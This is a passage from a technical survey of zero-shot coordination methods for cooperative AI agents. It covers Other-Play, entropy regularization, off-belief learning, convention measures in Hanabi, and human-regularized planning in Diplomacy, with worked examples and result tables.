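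Reshuffling the levers doesn't turn one plan into the other, and Other-Play gives both the same score. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always pull different levers in the second round after matching in the first, and the expected total drops to −1/2. In experiments, separate Other-Play runs learned both plans about equally often. A designer whose partner is equally likely to have either plan expects a total of 0, no more than from pulling levers at random throughout. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the same flaw explains some of the gap of more than eight points between the self-play and cross-play scores of SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

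They repaired the method with a tie-breaking function. Each designer trains up to 32 agents, uses the same fixed function to assign each a number, and keeps the agent with the highest number. Agents from separate runs then scored close to the best possible result, and the researchers proved that the repaired method is optimal for designers who share no labels. They were still dissatisfied, because the function can be entirely arbitrary and designers therefore have to agree on it in advance, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid.

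A preference for simplicity would be a less arbitrary tie-breaker, and it favours repeating over switching. In another of their games, though, the two players have slightly different roles, and after a mismatch the best plan is for one to switch and the other to stay. Nothing in the game indicates which player should switch, just as nothing about a dropped phone call determines who should call back. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have the agents choose at random, but Other-Play doesn't learn this because a fixed assignment scores higher.

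They proposed that designers may share only high-level ideas about how to train, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. By this stricter standard, the twelve Hanabi agents did not count as strangers, because they came from the same code.

### Keeping the agents undecided for longer

Other-Play also requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but may be hard elsewhere. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing one setting of an ordinary training algorithm has a similar effect without requiring a list.

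The setting is the weight of an entropy bonus. Many training algorithms add a small multiple of the agent's entropy to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If it takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, its entropy is $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Forkel and colleagues made the weight much larger than usual.

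A game with three actions shows why this helps. Matching on action 1 or on action 2 pays 2, and a clash between 1 and 2 costs 2. If either player chooses action 3, both get 1. Self-play agents settle on action 1 or action 2, and a pair with different habits gets −2. Suppose instead that the bonus stops the partner from settling, so it still chooses actions 1 and 2 with the same probability $q$ each. Then

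$$\text{action 1 or 2} = 2q - 2q + (1 - 2q) = 1 - 2q, \qquad \text{action 3} = 1.$$

Action 3 is better as long as the partner is undecided between the other two. Once the weight of the bonus exceeds a threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 in this game, every training run comes to favour action 3. The trained agents still choose quite randomly, so after training the researchers make each agent always take its most likely action.

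Forkel and colleagues prove that in any common-payoff game of this type, a large enough bonus makes training reach the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof applies to an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient and stores separate numbers for each situation. An earlier version of the paper also covered training with noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer that result only as a conjecture.

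In Hanabi, the effect was dramatic:

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The weight was 0.01 for the small bonus and 0.05 for the large one (0.08 with five players). With two players, agents from separate runs worked together almost as well as copies of the same agent did, with a loss of only 0.03 points in self-play score. This cross-play result was better than any specialised method had achieved, and it suggests that a routine setting caused much of the incompatibility researchers had blamed on self-play itself.

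The partners were again trained by the same rule, with only four or five seeds for each result, and Forkel and colleagues didn't test the agents with people. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good score. In the two-round game of Treutlein and colleagues, the theorem implies that a large enough bonus leads every agent to choose at random in both rounds. Their plans then don't conflict, but the agents average 0 when they could have averaged 1/2.

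Forkel and colleagues found a related problem in a guessing game where Alice sees an animal and Bob has to name it for a reward of 10, or −10 if he is wrong. Alice can show him the animal, which reduces their reward, or end the game for a safe reward of 1. When showing it takes away 3, agents with a large bonus learn to do so and earn 7. When it takes away 8, they could still earn 2, but Alice learns to take the safe 1 because Bob's choices during training are so random that she can't rely on him to name the animal she shows him. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, separately trained agents became compatible only when the bonus was so large that they no longer learned to play well.

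### Watching what the partner looks at

Removing arbitrary habits doesn't help when players must choose among options that are truly alike. People in this position can often look at each other. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), a method that gives agents a similar ability.

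The agents' networks assign weights to different parts of the image they receive, and these weights form an attention map. MATE extends Other-Play by giving each agent its partner's previous map at every step, translated into the agent's own labels. It also rewards each agent during training for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to.

In the researchers' test game, two agents must pick the same card out of five after seven steps in which they can adjust to each other. Agents trained by plain self-play always matched with copies of themselves, but matched with independently trained partners only at the chance rate of 0.2. Agents trained with Other-Play matched at the chance rate with both, and no entropy bonus raised matching between independently trained agents above chance. MATE agents scored 0.872 with copies and 0.823 with independently trained partners. During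 a game, their attention converged on one card, which both then picked.

The comparison favours MATE by design, because in this game the other methods give an agent no information about its partner's intentions. When Benintendi and colleagues removed the partner's map, MATE did no better than Other-Play. It also fell to chance without the training signal that ties attention to objects. When they kept the maps but removed Other-Play's relabelling, the agents scored perfectly with copies of themselves and at chance with independently trained partners. A channel for signals is therefore not enough, because agents that train together can develop another private code for using it.

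The advantage was smaller in OvercookedV2. In the simple Demo Cook layout, where one cook must infer the recipe from what the other does, MATE averaged 132 points in cross-play, compared with 125 for high-entropy training, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for ordinary self-play. MATE's lead over high-entropy training is well within the margin of error. The cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about two thirds of each game.

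Gessler and colleagues had measured 47 points for Other-Play in this layout. Benintendi and colleagues attribute their higher score to giving each agent an image centred on itself instead of a fixed map of the kitchen. With the fixed map, the agents had formed extra conventions about places in the kitchen, which relabelling the ingredients could not prevent.

MATE needs a program that detects the relevant objects during training, and a partner whose attention the agent can read. Two programs can exchange their attention maps directly, but a person would have to supply something equivalent, such as the direction of their gaze. Benintendi and colleagues have so far tested the method only with artificial partners.

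## Ignoring conventions: off-belief learning and its cost

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, so its agents can still share codes that a newcomer won't know. A more drastic approach is to assume that the partner shares no conventions at all. Such an agent uses grounded play, inferring from its partner's actions only what the rules guarantee. If a partner in Hanabi hints that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green, but the agent would need a convention or some other assumption about its partner to conclude that it is also playable.

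### The cat, the dog and the light

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced a small game, similar to Forkel and colleagues' guessing game, that shows when this caution pays. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, later used it to test language models, with the payoffs given here. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice moves first and has four options:

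- She can end the game for a shared reward of 1.
- She can remove the wall, which costs 5 but lets Bob see the animal.
- She can turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free.
- She can leave the light off, which is also free.

If the game is still going, Bob either names an animal or declines to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he is right, loses 10 if he is wrong, and gains 0.5 if he declines.

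If Alice removes the wall, Bob names the animal he sees and they end up with 5. If she uses the light as a signal, for instance "on" for cat and "off" for dog, they get 10 if Bob reads it the same way and lose 10 if he reads it the other way. Let $p$ be the probability that Bob shares her convention. If he guesses from the signal, its expected value is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which is more than 5 only when $p > 0.75$. The payoffs favour neither code, so for two strangers with nothing else to go on, $p$ is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0. They do best if Alice removes the wall, although a pair with a shared code could get twice as much.

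The threshold is above one half because one possible mistake loses more points than the other. If Alice removes the wall when Bob would have understood the light, they score 5 points less than if she had relied on the light. If she relies on the light and he misreads it, they score 15 points less than if she had removed the wall.

Agents trained by self-play don't learn to remove the wall. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents in separate runs and paired the Alice from each run with the Bob from every other run. About half of the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

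Assuming a random partner doesn't solve the problem either. A level-1 Alice, who best-responds to a Bob who chooses at random, won't give up 5 to show him an animal that he may then fail to name, so she ends the game for 1. In Hu and colleagues' runs, agents at higher levels of a cognitive hierarchy went straight from ending the game to using arbitrary light codes. That jump isn't inevitable, because an Alice who expected a level-1 Bob would know that he names any animal he can see, and would remove the wall. At level 1, though, treating Bob as random keeps Alice from relying on a code but also from relying on him to name an animal in plain view.

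### A random past and a competent future

Off-belief learning applies different assumptions to the partner's past and future actions. The designer starts with a fixed base policy, which at the first level chooses at random among the legal actions. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent considers everything it has observed and works out how likely each hidden state would be if all the players had followed the base policy so far.
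2. For each action it could take, it estimates the total reward if everyone follows the newly learned policy from now on.
3. It favours the action with the highest estimate.
4. For the next level, the policy just learned becomes the base policy, and the procedure starts again.

Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, $\pi_1$ the policy being learned and $h$ what the agent has observed. The value of being in that position is

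$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a complete history of the game, including what the agent couldn't see. $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected reward from that point on if everyone now follows $\pi_1$.

The Cat and Dog game can be solved by working backwards. An Alice who acts at random turns on the light one time in four whether she sees a cat or a dog, so Bob learns nothing about the animal from the light. Both animals remain equally likely, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he takes 0.5 instead. If the wall is gone, he names the animal he sees. Alice anticipates both responses, so to her the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5. She therefore removes the wall. In the experiment, agents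 at the first level did this and scored 5 with their own copies and with agents from other runs.

Bob's belief that Alice chose at random is false, but it is harmless here because he sees the same animal whatever her reason for removing the wall.

Hanabi has too many possible histories to calculate all this directly, so Hu and colleagues first trained a network to predict a player's hidden hand as if all past moves had been random. When an agent chooses an action in training, the program draws a new hand from this network's predictions, applies the action to the resulting imaginary game and lets the partner respond there. The agent learns from the rewards in that game. Suppose its partner has started to hint red whenever the agent's newest card is playable. The program redraws the hand without regard to this habit, so after a red hint the newest card is no more likely to be playable than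 the rules imply, and the agent gains nothing by learning the habit.

### Why separate runs agree

The first level is grounded because a random player's private information doesn't affect how likely it is to take any given action. When the agent applies Bayes' rule, the partner's choice multiplies the probability of every remaining possibility by the same factor, so the agent's beliefs change only because of what the rules reveal. Any other base policy that ignores private information has the same effect.

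In self-play, either light code is stable once both players have learned it. In off-belief learning, the base policy fixes what the light means before training starts. Bob then has a definite best reply to whatever he sees, and Alice has a definite best reply to Bob.

Separate training runs could still form different habits when actions are exactly tied. The theory avoids this by having agents choose Boltzmann-rationally, with a small amount of randomness that gives tied actions equal probability. Hu and colleagues proved that for any positive amount of this randomness, a base policy leads to exactly one learned policy. Trained networks only approximate that policy, and in the Cat and Dog experiment, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels. Some situations came up so rarely that the networks made errors in learning them, and these errors carried over to the next level and grew.

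The proof applies only when players take turns. If they act simultaneously and only once, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and the method is identical to self-play. A designer can restore a unique solution by putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player, but that solution may be poor. In the game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random. Each lever worth 1 then has an expected value of 0.1, and the 0.9 lever has only 0.09, so the second player chooses at random among the nine. The first player anticipates this and does the same. With very little added randomness, they earn about 0.11 on average, whereas Other-Play agents earn 0.9.

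### Adding conventions back one level at a time

Hu and colleagues trained off-belief agents at four levels for two-player Hanabi, with five runs per level. They compared these agents with SAD, the self-play baseline from their earlier Hanabi study, and with new Other-Play agents. They also tested every method with a clone trained on games from an online board game site.

| Agent | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With the clone of human players |
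|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents scored about three points less with their own copies than the agents with conventions did, but their scores barely fell when they were paired with agents from other runs. They played carefully, knowing both the colour and the number of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. For another 28 per cent or so they knew only the number, but Hu and colleagues found that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

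Level-2 agents interpret their partner's past moves as those of a level-1 player, who gives hints because they help. A hinted card is therefore more likely than the average card to be worth playing, and a partner that passes up a move that looks good may have seen a reason not to make it. These inferences go beyond what the rules guarantee, but separate runs reach nearly the same ones because the level-1 policy behind them is nearly the same in every run. About three quarters of the improvement with the clone between levels 1 and 4 comes at level 2.

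Agents still play better with some partners than others because of the order in which the conventions emerge. Hu and colleagues also tested agents with two Other-Play partners, one that signalled mostly with number hints and one that they had rewarded for giving colour hints. Level-4 agents scored 21.78 with the colour agent but only 14.46 with the number agent, with which level-2 agents scored 15.99. Other-Play agents scored 22.81 with the number agent, which was trained by the same method as they were, and 4.05 with the colour agent.

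At each off-belief level, the runs in the table share the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested whether shared code makes cross-play too easy, using Other-Play agents trained with several implementations. Agents from different implementations worked together about as well as agents from the same one. The test covered only the card game Yokai, and it is not known whether the result holds for off-belief learning.

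### How far play departs from the literal reading

Scores show that agents' conventions clash, but not how much the agents rely on them. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposes a more direct measure for Hanabi. For each card played, the measure calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

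In one example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. The player hasn't seen eight of the cards that match the hints. One is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. If players made 100 such plays and only ten failed, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

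The gap should be zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. In simulated games that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over two million plays. A positive gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content, but it doesn't prove there was a convention, because a partner who prefers to point out playable cards will also produce a positive gap.

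*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used the measure to compare off-belief agents with people. The agents include a fifth level, which Hu and colleagues released without reporting its results. The data on people cover 9,017 plays by 155 players on Hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
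|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

At level 1, the gap between the literal and actual failure rates is close to zero, as the theory suggests. Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier when hints are read literally, yet these plays fail less often. At level 5, three quarters of the gap comes from cards played immediately after a colour hint that pointed to them. These plays have a literal failure probability of 41.1 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent fail. The agents have in effect adopted the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped them from playing a card right after such a hint, the average score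 fell by 2.03 points, and the agents often played the card a turn later instead. Forbidding them to play cards known only from colour hints lowered the score by 5.77 points, although agents retrained under this restriction might lose less.

People respond to colour hints in much the same way as level-5 agents. The main difference is that people also treat a hint about one card as a reason to play another. In 193 cases, a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that no hint had ever pointed to. Based only on what the hints literally said, the probability of failure was 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of these plays failed. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little when they did.

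The difference between people and the agents doesn't seem to come from people reasoning through more levels. In situations where both groups used similar conventions, people did not resemble level 5 agents more than level 2 agents to a statistically significant degree. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to produce indirect hints. Agents at each level interpret a hint as one the level below would have given, so if lower levels never use a hint about one card to mean another, the next level has no examples of this to learn from.

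These players learned their indirect hints from a system of conventions that the Hanab.live community publishes and teaches. In one convention, the finesse, a player hints about one card to signal that the partner should play another from an agreed position. Even pairs with only one recorded game together, and little other recorded experience, had a gap of 22.1 percentage points. They could cooperate as strangers because they had learned the same system beforehand. The figure for people therefore describes trained players, and casual players may rely on conventions much less. The figure also doesn't measure skill, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the people 18.52.

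### Playing with models of trained players

The same community supplied the data for a benchmark that tests how well agents coordinate with such players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built two human proxies for two-player Hanabi from 101,096 games. They first trained clones on these games, then improved the clones by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. The original clones often lost all three lives, which scores zero in this benchmark, while the finished proxies almost never did so when playing with copies of themselves.

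The researchers kept the proxies and most of the games private so nobody could train agents specifically for the test. They released 1,858 two-player games for others to learn from. The table gives average scores with the proxies over 1,000 games.

| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
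| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning did best among the methods that used only the released data or none. It beat the clone-based method from the 2019 Overcooked study, even though that method had nearly two thousand human games to learn from. The agent with access to all the games scored only about a point and a half higher than off-belief learning. Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained off-belief agents for three players, so they couldn't test whether the method would also lead in three-player games.

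The agent in this test was at level 4, so the result doesn't show that ignoring all conventions works well with people. By that level it had developed several conventions, including the rule about colour hints that it shares with trained players. The other agents had also learned conventions, but theirs probably had less in common with those of the proxies.

In games neither agent had seen, the small clone predicted people's moves better than the off-belief agent did, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.86 compared with 1.33. But it scored only a tenth as many points when playing with the proxies.

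All these scores depend on how closely the proxies resemble people. The proxies' most likely move matched the human player's 63 per cent of the time, and they gave hints about as often as people did. Dizdarević and colleagues hadn't yet tested the proxies in games with people.

### When the partner does have a convention

The assumption that a partner has no conventions is itself a model of the partner, and it can be false. Fukushima and Puphal paired off-belief agents from different levels. The level-1 agent scored 19.33 points with a level-5 partner and 21.09 with a copy of itself. The level-5 agent kept treating colour hints as instructions to play. When its partner was the level-1 agent, 13.3 per cent of its plays right after a colour hint failed, compared with about one per cent when its partner was a copy of itself. An agent that ignores conventions can still lose points because its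 partner relies on them.

People seem to have similar trouble with partners whose hints don't follow their expectations. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based programs. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, chose hints by the action they wanted the person to take. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering how the person might interpret them. Judged by the literal content of the hints, people's plays were about equally risky with all three programs, but 34.4 per cent failed with Outer, compared with 14.4 per cent with Full and 17.6 per cent with Intentional. Outer isn't an off-belief agent, so this is only indirect evidence about how people would do with one.

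A grounded agent also misses what a partner conveys by staying silent. When level-1 agents played their newest card without any hint about it, they failed 13.9 percentage points more often than the literal calculation predicted. A helpful partner would probably have pointed out a playable card, so the lack of a hint suggested the card wasn't playable. A level-1 agent misses this because it treats the partner's earlier moves as random. Such plays were only 2 per cent of the total, so they did little harm overall.

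Ignoring conventions may lose more reward when partners play together long enough to develop one. Suppose Alice and Bob play Cat and Dog $n$ times and learn the result after each round. If Alice removes the wall every time, they earn $5n$. If she instead uses the light in the first round and Bob guesses what it means, they earn 0 on average in that round. They would then earn 10 in every later round if Bob keeps his interpretation and Alice adapts to it. Their total would be $10(n-1)$, which equals $5n$ after two rounds and exceeds it from the third onwards. After ten rounds, they would have 90 instead of 50.

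A level-1 off-belief Bob can't learn this code. Even if the light has been on for every cat and off for every dog in a hundred rounds, he treats the pattern as the result of random choices and declines to guess. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and form conventions during a game, and that off-belief learning doesn't capture this. Hayler and colleagues call the problem under-coordination, but they infer it from how the method works and didn't test off-belief agents.

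They still prefer under-coordination to relying on arbitrary conventions that the partner may not share. The Hanabi scores support this preference when nothing is known about the partner. Playing without conventions lowers an agent's score with a copy of itself by about three points, while an ordinary self-play agent loses more than 21 points when paired with a partner from another run. The argument is weaker for players on Hanab.live, most of whom have probably learned the same published system. In Cat and Dog terms, their $p$ is likely to be well above 0.75, and an agent that does not learn their code gives up points in every game.

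## Diplomacy: keeping self-play close to human play

An agent can learn human conventions from records of games and then search for better moves that stay close to what people do. Researchers at Meta developed this approach, called human-regularised planning, largely on the board game Diplomacy. Cooperation is more delicate in Diplomacy than in Overcooked or Hanabi, because players need help from rivals who also want to beat them.

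### Seven players and no messages

Each of the seven players commands the armies and fleets of a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and one unit for each, and anyone who gains 18 centres wins. On each turn, all the players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's.

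All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so a single unit can't dislodge a defender without support, which often has to come from a neighbouring player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes it as a game that no player can win without help from others. Players negotiate and may lie in the full game, but in the no-press version they can't send messages, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

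A support order works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. Suppose France and Germany would both gain if either of them took Belgium from England. If both attack, both fail because neither has support, and if both offer support, nobody attacks. Like the two people on a dropped phone call, they need to do different things but have no way to agree on who does which.

Games often end in a draw, and the researchers then gave each player a share of the win that depends on the number of centres $C_i$ it holds:

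$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59, 33 and 8 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

### Self-play with two players and with seven

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. One network proposes orders and another estimates how good a position is for each player. Each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium, and both networks learn from the result. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders, so DORA also tries changing the orders of neighboring units and keeps changes that help.

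The researchers first tested this method in a two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies. Five of the best players on the website webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78 per cent. DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium, since a program trained only to beat it won about 90 per cent of games against it.

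In seven-player games, the same method gave results that depended on the other players. The researchers compared DORA with DipNet and SearchBot, two agents that had learned from human games. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), was trained on more than 150,000 games. SearchBot adds planning to networks trained on human games. The researchers also trained a "human-start" agent by self-play, starting from networks trained on human games. The table shows the average score of one agent in games against six copies of another.

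| One agent | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (separate runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots scored less than an equal share, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 per cent. No single ranking by strength fits both results. Each agent played well only when the others followed its style.

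Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that seven-player Diplomacy probably has several incompatible equilibria. If everyone else expects Germany to attack Belgium with French support, an agent that has learned the reverse arrangement will get no help there, however good its tactics are. Two DORA agents that differed only in their random seed each did badly among copies of the other, which supports this explanation. But an agent facing unfamiliar opponents also meets positions it seldom saw in training, and these scores don't show how much that contributed. The six opponents were always programs, so the table is only indirect evidence about people.

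Starting from human play helped a great deal, but the benefit faded as self-play continued. The human-start agent scored 36.3 per cent with six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4 per cent after 300,000. For both scores, the researchers froze the network that proposed orders during training. When they let it learn too, the agent scored about 20 per cent or less.

### A penalty for leaving human play

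To stop this drift, an agent can keep comparing its choices with human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL that does this. It starts with an anchor policy $\tau$, which is a clone trained to predict people's moves. Each player $i$ is then assumed to choose the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

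$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is large when the agent often does things that people seldom do. The number $\lambda$ sets how much reward a given departure from human play must bring to be worthwhile. If the other players' policies are fixed and action $a$ has expected reward $Q(a)$, the best policy is

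$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

When $\lambda$ is very small, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest reward. When $\lambda$ is very large, the agent copies the anchor. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula describes a Boltzmann-rational player.

Suppose a player can either support a neighbour, which is worth 0.20, or attack, which is worth 0.25. In this position, people support 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent of the time. The odds of attacking are then

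$$\frac{\pi(\text{attack})}{\pi(\text{support})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\, e^{0.05/\lambda}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.036 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, always attacking gives a reward of 0.25 minus a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.16$, which leaves 0.09. Copying people exactly gives 0.21 with no penalty. Attacking 29 per cent of the time is slightly better, at 0.212 after the penalty.

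If the two orders were worth the same, the exponential factors would cancel and the agent would support 80 per cent of the time, as people do. So the method breaks ties the way people usually break them, which neither optimality nor self-play can do.

In Diplomacy, the values depend on what the other six players do, so the program has to plan for everyone at once:

1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
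2. The program repeatedly draws one set for each player and uses a value network to estimate how good the resulting position would be for each of them.
3. After each draw, every player's policy shifts toward orders that would have done well, while the penalty pulls it back toward the clone.
4. The agent chooses its orders from the average of its own policies over all the rounds.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this planner predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone in games against six clones. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it slightly outscored a planner with no penalty and predicted people's orders better. DORA's most likely order matched the human's only 29.1 per cent of the time.

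Planning can also make a model better at predicting people. Jacob and colleagues added a related form of search to a chess program that imitates strong amateurs, and the share of moves it predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. The gain was smaller for weaker players, perhaps because stronger players look further ahead. For the strong amateurs, it helped to assume that people were partly optimising, since a program that only imitates moves may miss the planning behind them.

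### The Diplodocus tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also builds the penalty into self-play training, producing an agent called Diplodocus. It replaces the single $\lambda$ with a range of values. During a game, Diplodocus plans as if each player's $\lambda$ could be anything from 0.0001, where the player mostly pursues reward, to 0.1, where the player stays close to typical human play. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so it mostly pursues reward itself while expecting the others to play roughly like people.

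The researchers tested two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named for the values of $\lambda$ used in training. For comparison, they also tested DORA and BRBot. BRBot was trained as a best response to the clone, much like the clone-trained agent in the 2019 Overcooked study. Each of the four agents played 50 games against six people, for a total of 200 games. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included one program but not which player it was. The researchers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

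The ranking below covers the 39 people and four agents that played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents and the country the player was assigned.

| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
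| 4 | Person | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Person | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored almost twice an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues cautioned that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly six points. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The 14-point lead over DORA is much more certain, at nearly three standard errors.

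DORA's score was close to an equal share, so it did not collapse the way self-play agents' scores do when they play Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. In Diplomacy, a player can still gain from its own tactics and from other people's mistakes, whereas a misread hint in Hanabi hurts both partners.

Three expert players then reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. One thought DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and the expert thought it failed to account for the fact that people may act out of revenge instead of choosing their best move. The same expert criticised BRBot for signalling friendship to every neighbour at once, because none of them could learn anything from the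 signal.

The experts disagreed about much else. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. A third noticed that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after a player had declined it. The anchor is a model of people in general, and it doesn't change when a particular person refuses.

Because Diplodocus used such a small $\lambda$ for its own moves, it could still surprise people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a professional player named Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players in no-press games often take as an act of war. Diplodocus finished in a very strong position.

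### The same idea in Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used the human anchor for Hanabi in three steps, which gave their agent the name piKL3:

1. They trained a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. Starting from this clone, they used piKL with several values of $\lambda$ to produce a human model that covers a range of skill levels.
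2. They trained an agent as a best response to this model, with a small penalty for moves that the original clone considered unlikely.
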